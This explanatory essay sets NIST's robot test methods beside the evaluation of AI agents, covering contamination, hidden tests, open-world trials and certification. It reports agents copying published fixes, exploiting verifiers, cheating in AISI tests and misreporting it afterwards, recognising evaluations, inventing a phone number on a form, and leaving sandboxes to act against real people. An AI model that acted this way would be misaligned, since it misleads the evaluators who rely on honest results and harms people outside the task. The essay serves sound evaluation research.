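These are exceptions for robots, but agents routinely face the maze problem. The answer to a code repair task is text, so an agent that already has it can pass without understanding the fault. A model that trains on thousands of other repairs may get better at repairs in general, like the driver on the stairs. But if it learns the answer to one benchmark task, its score rises and it may be no better at the next repair.

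### Answers learned in training

Contamination is hard to avoid in benchmarks built from public projects, because the correct repairs are often online before a model's training begins. Repeating the test doesn't reveal contamination. An agent that has memorised a repair may succeed 30 times out of 30, and eight laboratories could all measure the same inflated success rate.

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new tasks of the same kind. Suppose an agent solves 80% of a public set and 60% of a new one. The new tasks may be harder, so the evaluator also runs an older model whose training ended before the public answers appeared. If that model scores 50% on the public set and 45% on the new one, difficulty explains about 5 points of the agent's 20-point gap, and contamination may explain the other 15. This estimate is rough because the extra difficulty may lower the agent's score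 by more or less than it lowers the older model's.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that hasn't learned an answer may still find it on the internet or in files left in the sandbox. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents did this on SWE-bench Pro, whose coding tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. The audit comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, and so competes with some of the companies whose models it tested.

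Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgement. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, which was included in the container. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the answer instead of working it out.

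Cursor then hid the project's history until scoring and blocked internet access, except to approved sites from which agents could install software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
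| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, very high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment changed how the models compared, as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the open environment and trailed it by more than 4 in the sealed one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 15 points to 6, so someone who saw only the open scores would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

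If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieval, it both retrieved the answer and passed on about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when its internet connection was blocked, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the published repair. Some of the fall may also have come from losing access to documentation, which a human programmer would also read, rather than to answers.

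The prompt also affects how much agents copy. Agents looked for existing answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Two laboratories with the same open sandbox could therefore get different amounts of copying if their prompts differed.

Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks, because it recommends its own private benchmark, CursorBench. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, and publishing that result makes the audit more credible. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later project history from their images, but Cursor used copies from before that change. A laboratory with up-to-date images should therefore see less copying from the history, though an open internet connection would still expose the published repairs.

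Some tests can't block the internet. BrowseComp, for example, measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked online through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases where Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The same model hardly lost any points when Cursor sealed its environment, so a model that rarely copies on one test may still do so on another.

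An evaluator could count copying a published fix as a fault, just as giving advice to a robot's operator is a fault. The evaluator has to set that rule in advance and tell the agent, because it is often sensible for a programmer to look for an existing fix. If the test is meant to show whether an agent can get a company's software working again, a copied fix may be a good result.

### Exploiting the verifier

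An administrator watching a stair-climbing test would notice if the robot drove around the stairs, but a verifier checks only what its author programmed it to check. An agent can therefore sometimes pass without doing the task. One agent in Cursor's audit obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its solution.

Robotics teams exploit rules too, as one did with ARIAC's cost formula, but people planned that strategy before their software ran. An agent can find a loophole during an attempt, even if nobody told it to look for one.

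The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which are hidden-string tasks like those in the joint exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor checked the record of each attempt for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models. All of them tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

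AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. The rates are minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

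AISI had misconfigured one task so that it had no solution. A robot on a staircase it couldn't climb would fail, but the agent kept looking for other ways to succeed. It eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A broken task can therefore create a security risk as well as lower a score, which is another reason to run a reference solution first.

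Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of situations that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next-best model.

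Fable 5.2 still exploited a flaw in how one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task measured a program's speed. In other attempts, it described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code. At first these attempts looked honest, and peralice suspected that the grader had marked them wrongly. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Peralice also raises the possibility that the model cheated less partly because it recognised the tests.

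### Recognising the test

Engineers can build a machine to recognise its test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that polluted less in laboratory tests. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

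Chinese models can also recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

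A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal workings to try to distinguish suspecting a test from acting on that suspicion. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated behavioural audit, these tools linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

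In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

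Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For example, if a test measures whether an agent stops when it sees a warning, an agent that thinks the test is about finishing the job might ignore the warning, even though it would have stopped during real work.

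peralice added a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In one situation where a shortcut was tempting, the share of Fable 5.2's attempts with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The drop for Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, but the sentence may have worked because it also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

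Mythos 5 behaved aggressively in an AISI evaluation, and newer models did better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the same test can't settle this, because both explanations predict that the newer models will do well again.

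Small details of a sandbox can also affect results when an agent can recognise a test. In one of Cursor's tasks, the container held a version of a program in which the bug had already been fixed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already solved it, and went looking for the solution. A laboratory that built its container with the older version might have seen the agent honestly try to fix the bug.

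NIST's practice of making tests abstract could be a disadvantage when testing AI agents. A robot can't tell that a stepfield is a stand-in for rubble, but an agent may infer that it is in a test if the simulated company has only three employees and a password file that looks like bait. Evaluators can add realistic detail, though other laboratories then have more to reproduce.

### When an agent leaves the test

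OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and acted on outside systems. In one case, OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to reports mentioned in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

AISI had its own incident in a cybersecurity evaluation, where it had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the agents ran on models from both companies.

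AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the evaluations, and it was able to resume most of them.

These precautions also change the test. An agent with restricted internet access has fewer tools, so its score may not be comparable with scores from before the restriction. If a live monitor stops an agent that is attacking an outside system, the attempt should count as a fault. A false alarm is an equipment failure, so the evaluator should repeat the attempt. Otherwise, laboratories whose monitors raise more false alarms would report lower scores.

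### Hidden tests, new variants and closer reading

One way to prevent contamination is to keep the test away from developers. NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to do this. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers contribute a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of datasets and tasks.

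The three tests use data on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. According to PYMNTS, the programme is focusing at first on models that work with images and text, so it does not yet test agents in sandboxes. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

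Hidden data should keep answers out of training data and search results, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, and it can't fix a faulty verifier. It is also harder to protect when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. Google DeepMind has piloted a possible solution, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as double-blind testing in cryptographically secure environments. In double-blind designs generally, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's inner workings.

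Evaluators could also publish their method for generating tasks and keep only the details of each trial secret. For example, a program might generate database repair tasks by varying the type of fault, its location and the contents of the database. Developers could practise on as many examples as they liked, which would mostly improve their agents' ability to repair databases. This comes close to NIST's rule that tests should surprise nobody. An outside laboratory could use the same program to make its own tasks.

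The new tasks might be harder than the old ones, so evaluators would need to run a few reference agents on both. A program also cannot generate every kind of task. It can vary a missing database entry much more easily than a subtle design mistake in a large piece of software. And an agent may learn patterns in the generated tasks, just as a robot's tracks may suit one step height.

Whichever test they use, evaluators still have to check how agents got their results. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated unnoticed in those results, though it can't know about cheating it missed. Reviewing transcripts slows evaluations down, and cheating can undermine them anyway. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

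Reading every record would be impractical in a large study. If eight laboratories made 36,000 attempts in total and a person spent five minutes on each record, that would take 3,000 hours. AI monitors can pick out suspicious attempts, and people can read those along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the monitors miss. Monitoring may get harder, however. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that some of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

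### What secrecy costs

An outside laboratory can't copy an apparatus that it isn't allowed to see. AITE is therefore like NIST's original plan for robots, in which each certified site would specialise in one kind of test. Models tested at the same site can be compared, but with only one site, nobody can estimate the variance between laboratories, and outsiders can't independently check the results.

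Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Z.ai could correct Terminal-Bench 2.0 because its tasks were public. If a hidden verifier rejected correct answers, every model would get a lower score and developers might never learn why. Whoever runs a hidden test therefore needs to check it more thoroughly than a public one, perhaps by paying outside experts to try to solve the tasks.

Testing bodies have less reason to hide the procedure, the metric and the rules for faults, because these reveal few answers. Some still keep their methods private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government withheld key documents about its voluntary framework from a nonprofit group, despite an agreement they had reached in September after a lawsuit. Some of the documents may contain sensitive details, but another laboratory can't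 build even an approximate copy of a test without a description of the method.

A small group of laboratories could share the same hidden tasks to compare their results, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. If each laboratory independently had a 2% chance of leaking the tasks in a year, the chance of keeping them secret for that year would fall from 98% with one laboratory to 85% with eight (0.98⁸).

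The group could also publish a digest of the hidden tasks before testing begins, then release the tasks when it replaces them a year or two later. Anyone could check the released tasks against the digest to confirm that they hadn't changed. Outsiders could also look for mistakes, regrade the saved attempts and build their own copies of the environment. But they couldn't use those copies to test a newer model fairly, because it might have learned the released answers.

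## Does a good score predict performance outside the test?

An agent can earn a good score on a sealed test without cheating and still fail at the job its buyer has in mind. Robot buyers face the same uncertainty. A bomb squad needs a robot that can reach a suspicious package on the second floor, and a robot that climbs NIST's test staircase may not be able to do that.

NIST claims that a robot and its operator probably can't carry out a mission if they can't complete the tests that represent it. If they complete the tests reliably, NIST says, they are much more likely to succeed in the mission, even in complicated and unfamiliar surroundings.

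Suppose 100 robots take the same suite of tests and then attempt the same mission. Of the 60 that fail the suite, three (5%) complete the mission, and of the 40 that pass, 28 (70%) do. Both parts of NIST's claim hold here, but a squad that treated a pass as a guarantee would be wrong about 12 of the 40 robots that passed.

Real missions rarely show clearly whether test scores predict performance, because squads that buy only robots with good scores never find out how the others would have done. NIST's guide reports no field results showing that good scores predict performance. It mentions a purchase of about $32 million worth of light reconnaissance robots for field testing in Afghanistan, but not how they performed there. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi write in *Counter-Improvised Explosive Device Training Using Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* that the tests have put "quantifiably more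 capable and reliable robots" in users' hands, but they give no figures from deployments either.

Four exercises in 2015 offered a chance to check whether test scores predict performance in the field. More than 200 bomb technicians trained on 30 tests, most of them with their own organisations' robots. Many squads had probably bought those robots without seeing test scores, so the group likely included weak robots as well as strong ones. A researcher could have recorded the scores and compared them with how each squad's robot did on later callouts of similar difficulty.

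### When each skill works alone

Small risks of failure add up over a mission. If a mission needs five skills that each work 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all five will work on 59% of missions (0.9⁵). If each skill works 80% of the time, the level NIST's usual rule is meant to demonstrate, all five will work on 33%. Real missions may go better because a good driver can often back up and try again.

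Tasks that combine skills can also go worse than the separate test scores suggest, because skills interfere with each other. A robot might cross a field of ramps 30 times out of 30 and pick up a heavy object from flat ground 30 times out of 30. When it has to carry the object across the ramps, the weight may tip it over, the shaking may loosen its grip, or the object may block the camera's view ahead. Both test results were correct, but neither test could have revealed these problems because each covered only one skill.

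NIST has turned this combination into a test. The robot carries light and weighted objects over crossing ramps pitched at 15 degrees, forwards and then in reverse, and the operator has to learn to stow the load so the robot doesn't roll over. Jacoff and colleagues also suggest combining five or more tests into a mission profile. A building search, for instance, could include doors, stairs, hallways, handling objects and reading targets.

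Testers can't try every combination of tests, because thirty tests make 435 pairs, not counting larger groups. They have to work out from the mission which skills the robot will need at the same time.

### Choosing the tests for a mission

NIST advises buyers to pick 5 to 10 tests that are essential to their missions and add others to make a suite of 20 to 30. For each test, the buyer sets a target and a lower limit, which leaves developers some room for trade-offs. NIST gives these essentials for a light reconnaissance robot:

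| Test | Why the user needs it |
|---|---|
| Weight of the robot and its controls | People have to carry it a long way |
| Near and far vision | The operator watches for distant trouble and reads things close up |
| Inspection in a 20 cm space | The robot looks or shelters under vehicles |
| Wet steel stairs at 45 degrees | It has to reach upper floors |
| Radio range, especially without a line of sight | It works inside buildings |

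The other tests, such as endurance and driving through water, check that a robot that does well on the essential tests has no serious weakness elsewhere. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, a US military body, chose 27 tests for its reconnaissance robots. A group of 13 federal, state and local bomb squads around Washington chose 29 for robots that would handle suspicious packages on buses and trains.

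A suite's scores can predict performance only on the tasks its designers thought to include. A squad that leaves out the door test may buy a robot that has excellent scores but can't get into the building. The squad could look for such gaps by listing the failures from past callouts and checking which test, if any, would have predicted each one.

NIST also advises buyers to set their limits at levels that tested robots have already reached, since requiring the best result on every test may rule out every robot. But a robot can meet those limits and still not be good enough for the mission, even if it is the best one available.

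### A bus and a missile silo

To see whether the skills work together, NIST puts standard targets and tasks into realistic scenes. In one scene, a robot starts at an operator's position 150 metres from a commuter bus and has to clear the bus of packages. Briefcases, backpacks and boxes weighing 5 or 10 kg lie under seats, on seats or on an overhead shelf at the front, middle and rear. From each location, the robot must take the heaviest package of each type that it can manage to a more distant site for the squad to disable. If the robot can't remove a package, it should disable the package on the bus.

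A robot could pass separate tests of moving through narrow aisles, reaching and lifting, and still get stuck turning around with a box in its gripper, a failure the bus scene would reveal.

The old missile silo near NIST's headquarters presents difficulties that the standard apparatus doesn't. Its stairs rise at 40 degrees, one of the standard settings, but each step is 9 inches (23 cm) high instead of the standard 20 cm. The underground rooms also weaken the radio signal. A robot that passed the stairs test at 40 degrees could still fail on the way into the silo.

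Standard targets help explain such failures. If an operator misses a mock bomb under a trailer but can read the eye chart beside it, the camera probably wasn't the problem. They also allow comparison with the original test. If an operator reads nine charts out of ten on the test course but only five out of ten in the silo, the surroundings probably caused the drop.

With results from enough robots, NIST could calculate which standard tests best predict success in these scenes. This would be much easier than following robots into the field, but the evidence would be weaker because the bombs in the scenes are fake and the operators know it.

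### From simulated tools to the real world

Evaluators of AI agents can also choose how realistic to make a test. For example, an agent might have to arrange a meeting by email. In the simplest environment, a synthetic mail tool confirms that the message was sent and returns a scripted reply. A realistic sandbox runs an actual mail server with simulated recipients. In an open-world evaluation, the agent sends from a real mailbox, and its message may land in a spam folder or get an answer two days later. The synthetic tool is the easiest for another laboratory to copy, but the test with a real mailbox is the most like the work the agent would actually do.

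Benchmarks need tasks with precise goals and automatic checks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this can make scores overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers can train a model on anything specified precisely enough to be a benchmark, so its score may rise faster than its general ability. For example, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in an essay version of the paper that project maintainers would reject many of the code repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests.

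Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail for a reason that has little to do with the ability under test. For example, a website might stop an agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent may still do the job well if a person takes a few seconds to solve the puzzle for it. The first half of NIST's claim, that failing the tests predicts failing the mission, is therefore less reliable for agents than for robots, since a robot that can't climb the test stairs will probably have trouble with other stairs.

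Kapoor and colleagues want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks. These evaluations typically involve a few tasks in a real setting that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent with incidental obstacles, and evaluators read its records closely instead of relying on an average score. An evaluation doesn't need all of these features. For example, the team counts an Anthropic project in which agents built a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), even though the agents worked in a sandbox.

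#### Publishing an app

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review that follow. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

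People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw's background program. Under the robot rules, the crash would be a fault, but the team counted it as an infrastructure problem and acknowledges that this was a judgement call.

The fifth was the agent's own error. While waiting for the review, it couldn't find the login details it had been given earlier and asked for help. It then found a stored key and carried on. Like the robot carrying a load over ramps, the agent had the separate skills but had trouble combining them, in this case over a long run. A short login test would probably have missed this problem.

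The records also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The team had told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged this. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing. A verifier that checked only whether Apple had published the app would have missed both problems and recorded a success.

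One success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent with only a 20% chance of publishing an app would succeed on its first attempt one time in five. By the reasoning behind NIST's robot rule, a single success shows at least 20% reliability with 80% confidence. Showing at least 80% reliability with the same confidence would take eight successes in a row. At about $1,000 per attempt, that would cost about $8,000, and it would put eight test apps in Apple's review queue. About $975 of each $1,000 was spent on checking the status of Apple's review, and a better scaffold could greatly reduce that expense.

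Kapoor and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent could do the job at all, rather than how reliably, because something barely possible now may soon be common. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it so that the company could prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by agents.

Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Apple may change its forms, and a later agent could find the published account of the first run. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the run does not show how the agent would handle a rejection.

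Evaluators could make such experiments easier to compare by borrowing NIST's embedded targets. For example, they could give an agent several real tasks, each with a form that requires a detail the agent doesn't have, and count how often it asks a person and how often it invents an answer. These rates would mean much the same thing in each task, even if the tasks had little else in common. Evaluators would have to correct any invented answers before the forms went to a real company.

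### Testing agents on an employer's own work

An employer can also test agents on work its staff already do. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

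Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly without showing whether the best one is good enough for a particular job. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmark makers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from older ones, not to match what people can do. The 65% is also a share of the points on Epoch's marking scheme, not of finished jobs. A chart with the right data and the wrong labels might earn most of its points and still be unfit to publish.

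These results come from one research group, and a law firm or hospital might get different ones. They may also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three of his own work tasks, and they failed all three. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, the leading models were earning about two-thirds of the points on the later set of tasks, though those tasks are different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

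### TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) would help organisations build their own assessments of this kind. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the framework, an assessment is a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The framework covers agents as well as simpler AI systems.

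Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds might first decide that the agent must pay valid claims and resist false ones. It could then write 200 simulated claims and have staff try to talk the agent into undeserved refunds. After running both tests, it would consider whether the results justify letting the agent deal with customers.

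The staff session would be worth the effort. Anthropic has let Claude-based agents run small shops. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Wall Street Journal staff manipulated one agent into giving away all its products, even though Anthropic had reported that the business was making a profit every week.

According to Marks, a technology risk consultant, NIST's draft warns that a system optimised for a benchmark may not do well in the real world, and recommends combining several methods, including real-world testing. Marks suggests that anyone relying on the results also ask what the organisation didn't test.

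The framework has no shared catalogue of tests like the one robot buyers use. An agent's results on the shop's 200 claims may predict how it will treat the shop's customers, but the shop can't use them to compare the agent with one that another shop has tested. If both shops also ran a few public tests without changing them, they could at least compare those results.

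## Who certifies the result, and how long does it stay valid?

A shop that can't test an agent itself may want someone else to vouch for it. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, person or laboratory meets stated requirements. People often confuse it with the other activities in this table:

| Activity | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test method | How to measure something | ASTM publishes the stairs test |
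| Accrediting a laboratory | Whether a laboratory can run the test competently | An accreditation body inspects a test site |
| Testing a product | How one configuration performed | A robot completes 27 climbs out of 30 |
| Certifying a product | Whether it meets a requirement | A certifier confirms that the robot meets a set minimum |
| Licensing an operator | Whether a person may use it | An authority allows someone to fly a drone for work |

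A robot can do well on a stair test without being certified, and it can fail a test at an accredited laboratory. NIST explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it doesn't certify anybody, so an advertisement for a "NIST-certified" robot would be wrong whatever the robot's score. Other organisations may issue certificates based on NIST's drone tests. NIST suggests wording in which the organisation certifies the pilot and credits NIST only with developing the tests. The certificate may spell out NIST's name but can't carry its logo.

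NIST reviews each robot result several times before adding it to its database. After the administrator and operator initial the form, the team of administrators reviews it twice, the developer reviews an electronic copy, and the test director reviews it again alongside the video. The reviewers confirm that the form describes what the robot did, but they don't decide whether the robot is good enough.

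### Buyers set the pass mark

NIST lets buyers decide how reliable a robot must be. A squad that can send in a second robot might accept less than the usual 80% reliability, while one that gets only one chance might ask for more. According to NIST, military and civilian organisations had used the ground robot tests to specify more than $60 million worth of purchases by October 2024.

NIST's database shows buyers how many robots meet each limit they are considering. Suppose seven of the 12 robots in the database can climb 40-degree stairs, but only two can climb 45-degree stairs. If 40 degrees is enough for the mission, NIST would advise the buyer to choose that limit and use other tests to compare the seven. The five or so most important tests usually make the decision easy. NIST prefers this to a list of requirements written in advance, because requirements often conflict. It says such lists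 have led "over and over again" to disappointment, excessive cost or both.

The test results don't include the price, so some buyers have asked each developer what it would supply for a fixed sum. For $100,000, one developer might offer two robots, an arm, a fibre-optic cable and shipping boxes, while another might offer one basic robot with a simple controller and a weak radio.

Agent buyers could do the same. At the costs on the Snorkel AI leaderboard, a buyer with enough similar work could get about 42 solved checkpoints for $1,000 from GPT-6 Astra at very high effort, or 111 at medium effort. Medium effort looks much better on this measure, unless failures are expensive or the buyer needs the few extra checkpoints that only very high effort can solve.

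#### Checking what arrives

The robot a buyer receives may not perform as well as the one NIST tested. NIST therefore suggests an acceptance test, in which the developer's expert operator repeats the tests the buyer used to specify the purchase. The delivered robot should reach at least 80% of the original result. Buyers can change this percentage, especially if they ordered a slightly different configuration.

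The rule is easy to apply to a rate. If the original robot completed 1.8 climbs a minute, the delivered one must complete at least 1.44. Other results are harder. Eighty per cent of a 45-degree incline is 36 degrees, which falls between two settings of the staircase. Eighty per cent of 27 successes is 21.6, so a robot with 22 successes in 30 would meet the rule but fail NIST's usual reliability requirement. The contract should therefore state the required result for each test.

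An acceptance test would also be useful for an agent, particularly one that runs on a provider's computers, where the buyer can't see whether the model has changed. Suppose the agent originally solved 60% of a large set of similar tasks, and the buyer tries 100 of them after delivery. Under the 80% rule, the agent has to solve at least 48. If its true success rate is still 60%, it will fail the test about 0.5% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, it will still pass about 69% of the time. The rule catches a badly degraded agent but often misses a drop of 10 points, so a buyer who cares about that difference needs more attempts or a stricter limit.

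### Scoring the operator against an expert

More than 250 bomb technicians have used NIST's tests for training. A typical session has ten basic tests of 5 or 10 minutes each, and the operator's score is a percentage of the expert's rate. NIST suggests three possible bands for eventual certification:

| Share of the expert's rate | Suggested category |
|---|---|
| 0–39% | Novice |
| 40–79% | Proficient |
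| 80–100% | Expert |

These bands are examples, and each community can set its own. The percentage also depends on the expert. A technician who completes 0.9 repetitions a minute scores 45% against an expert who completes two. If a new expert with the same robot completes 2.5, the technician drops to 36% and becomes a "novice", even though the technician's performance hasn't changed. A certificate that included both rates would avoid this confusion.

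NIST calls robot operation a "very perishable" skill and suggests that organisations test their operators periodically. Someone certified two years ago may have hardly driven a robot since, so the certificate may not reflect their current skill.

#### A credential made of buckets

Drone pilots already have credentials based on NIST's tests. The apparatus is a set of lumber stands, each holding white buckets that point in different directions, with a green ring inside each bucket. The pilot photographs the ring, which is fully visible only if the drone is aligned with the bucket. NIST's *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023) requires 40 of these alignments, plus accurate landings, within a time limit. An extreme deviation from the flight path ends the trial.

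The Basic Proficiency Evaluation for Remote Pilots, or BPERP, uses the same kind of apparatus. Vertical Aviation International's *Raising the Bar for sUAS* explains that the test has one phase of manoeuvring and two of flying between stands, and that each agency sets its own pass mark. The US Federal Aviation Administration has no practical flying exam for remote pilots, and the article's author, who has given BPERP to novice and experienced pilots, hopes it will fill that gap. By February 2022, the Airborne Public Safety Association was offering BPERP certification and training courses for the people who run the tests, according to sUAS News' *AIRT and APSA Collaborate to Support Public Safety Drone Use* (2022).

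Texas and Colorado have used the tests for state-wide credentials, as Frazier reports on the website Police1. DRONERESPONDERS's *NIST UAS online course on FAA Safety Team (FAAST) Website* (2021) also lists Canada and the Civil Air Patrol, a US volunteer organisation, as users.

Under NIST's *Pocket Guide for Aerial Drones* (2023), an agency that designs its own credential chooses the test lane, the time limit, the lighting and whether pilots may look at the drone or must turn their backs and rely on the screen. It also sets the minimum score, such as 40%, 60% or 80% of an expert's. Two pilots could therefore hold certificates with the same title after passing very different tests.

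Even the names of the levels vary. In NIST's suggested certificate wording, the BPERP is Level 1, but AirData, a drone software company, lists it as a separate pass-or-fail test that departments run themselves. This inconsistency matters when one jurisdiction borrows pilots from another in an emergency. If the certificate listed the settings and the score, the borrowing agency could apply its own pass mark.

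The pilots can score one another and then "attest" to the results, as golfers do in a tournament. This makes the test cheap but less independent. The photographs are a safeguard because someone else can rescore them later.

Similar credentials could exist for people who supervise agents. An employer might plant mistakes in 30 agent-written reports and count how many a supervisor finds. If an expert finds 27 and the supervisor finds 18, the supervisor scores 67% of the expert's result. This would measure a skill that the agent's score leaves out, but the employer would need fresh reports for each test.

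### Agents in late 2026

Agent evaluation still lacks much of what such certificates would depend on. In January 2026, NIST released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's list of AI news in early December included no final version. Even if an evaluator follows all the practices, that does not show that the agent performed well.

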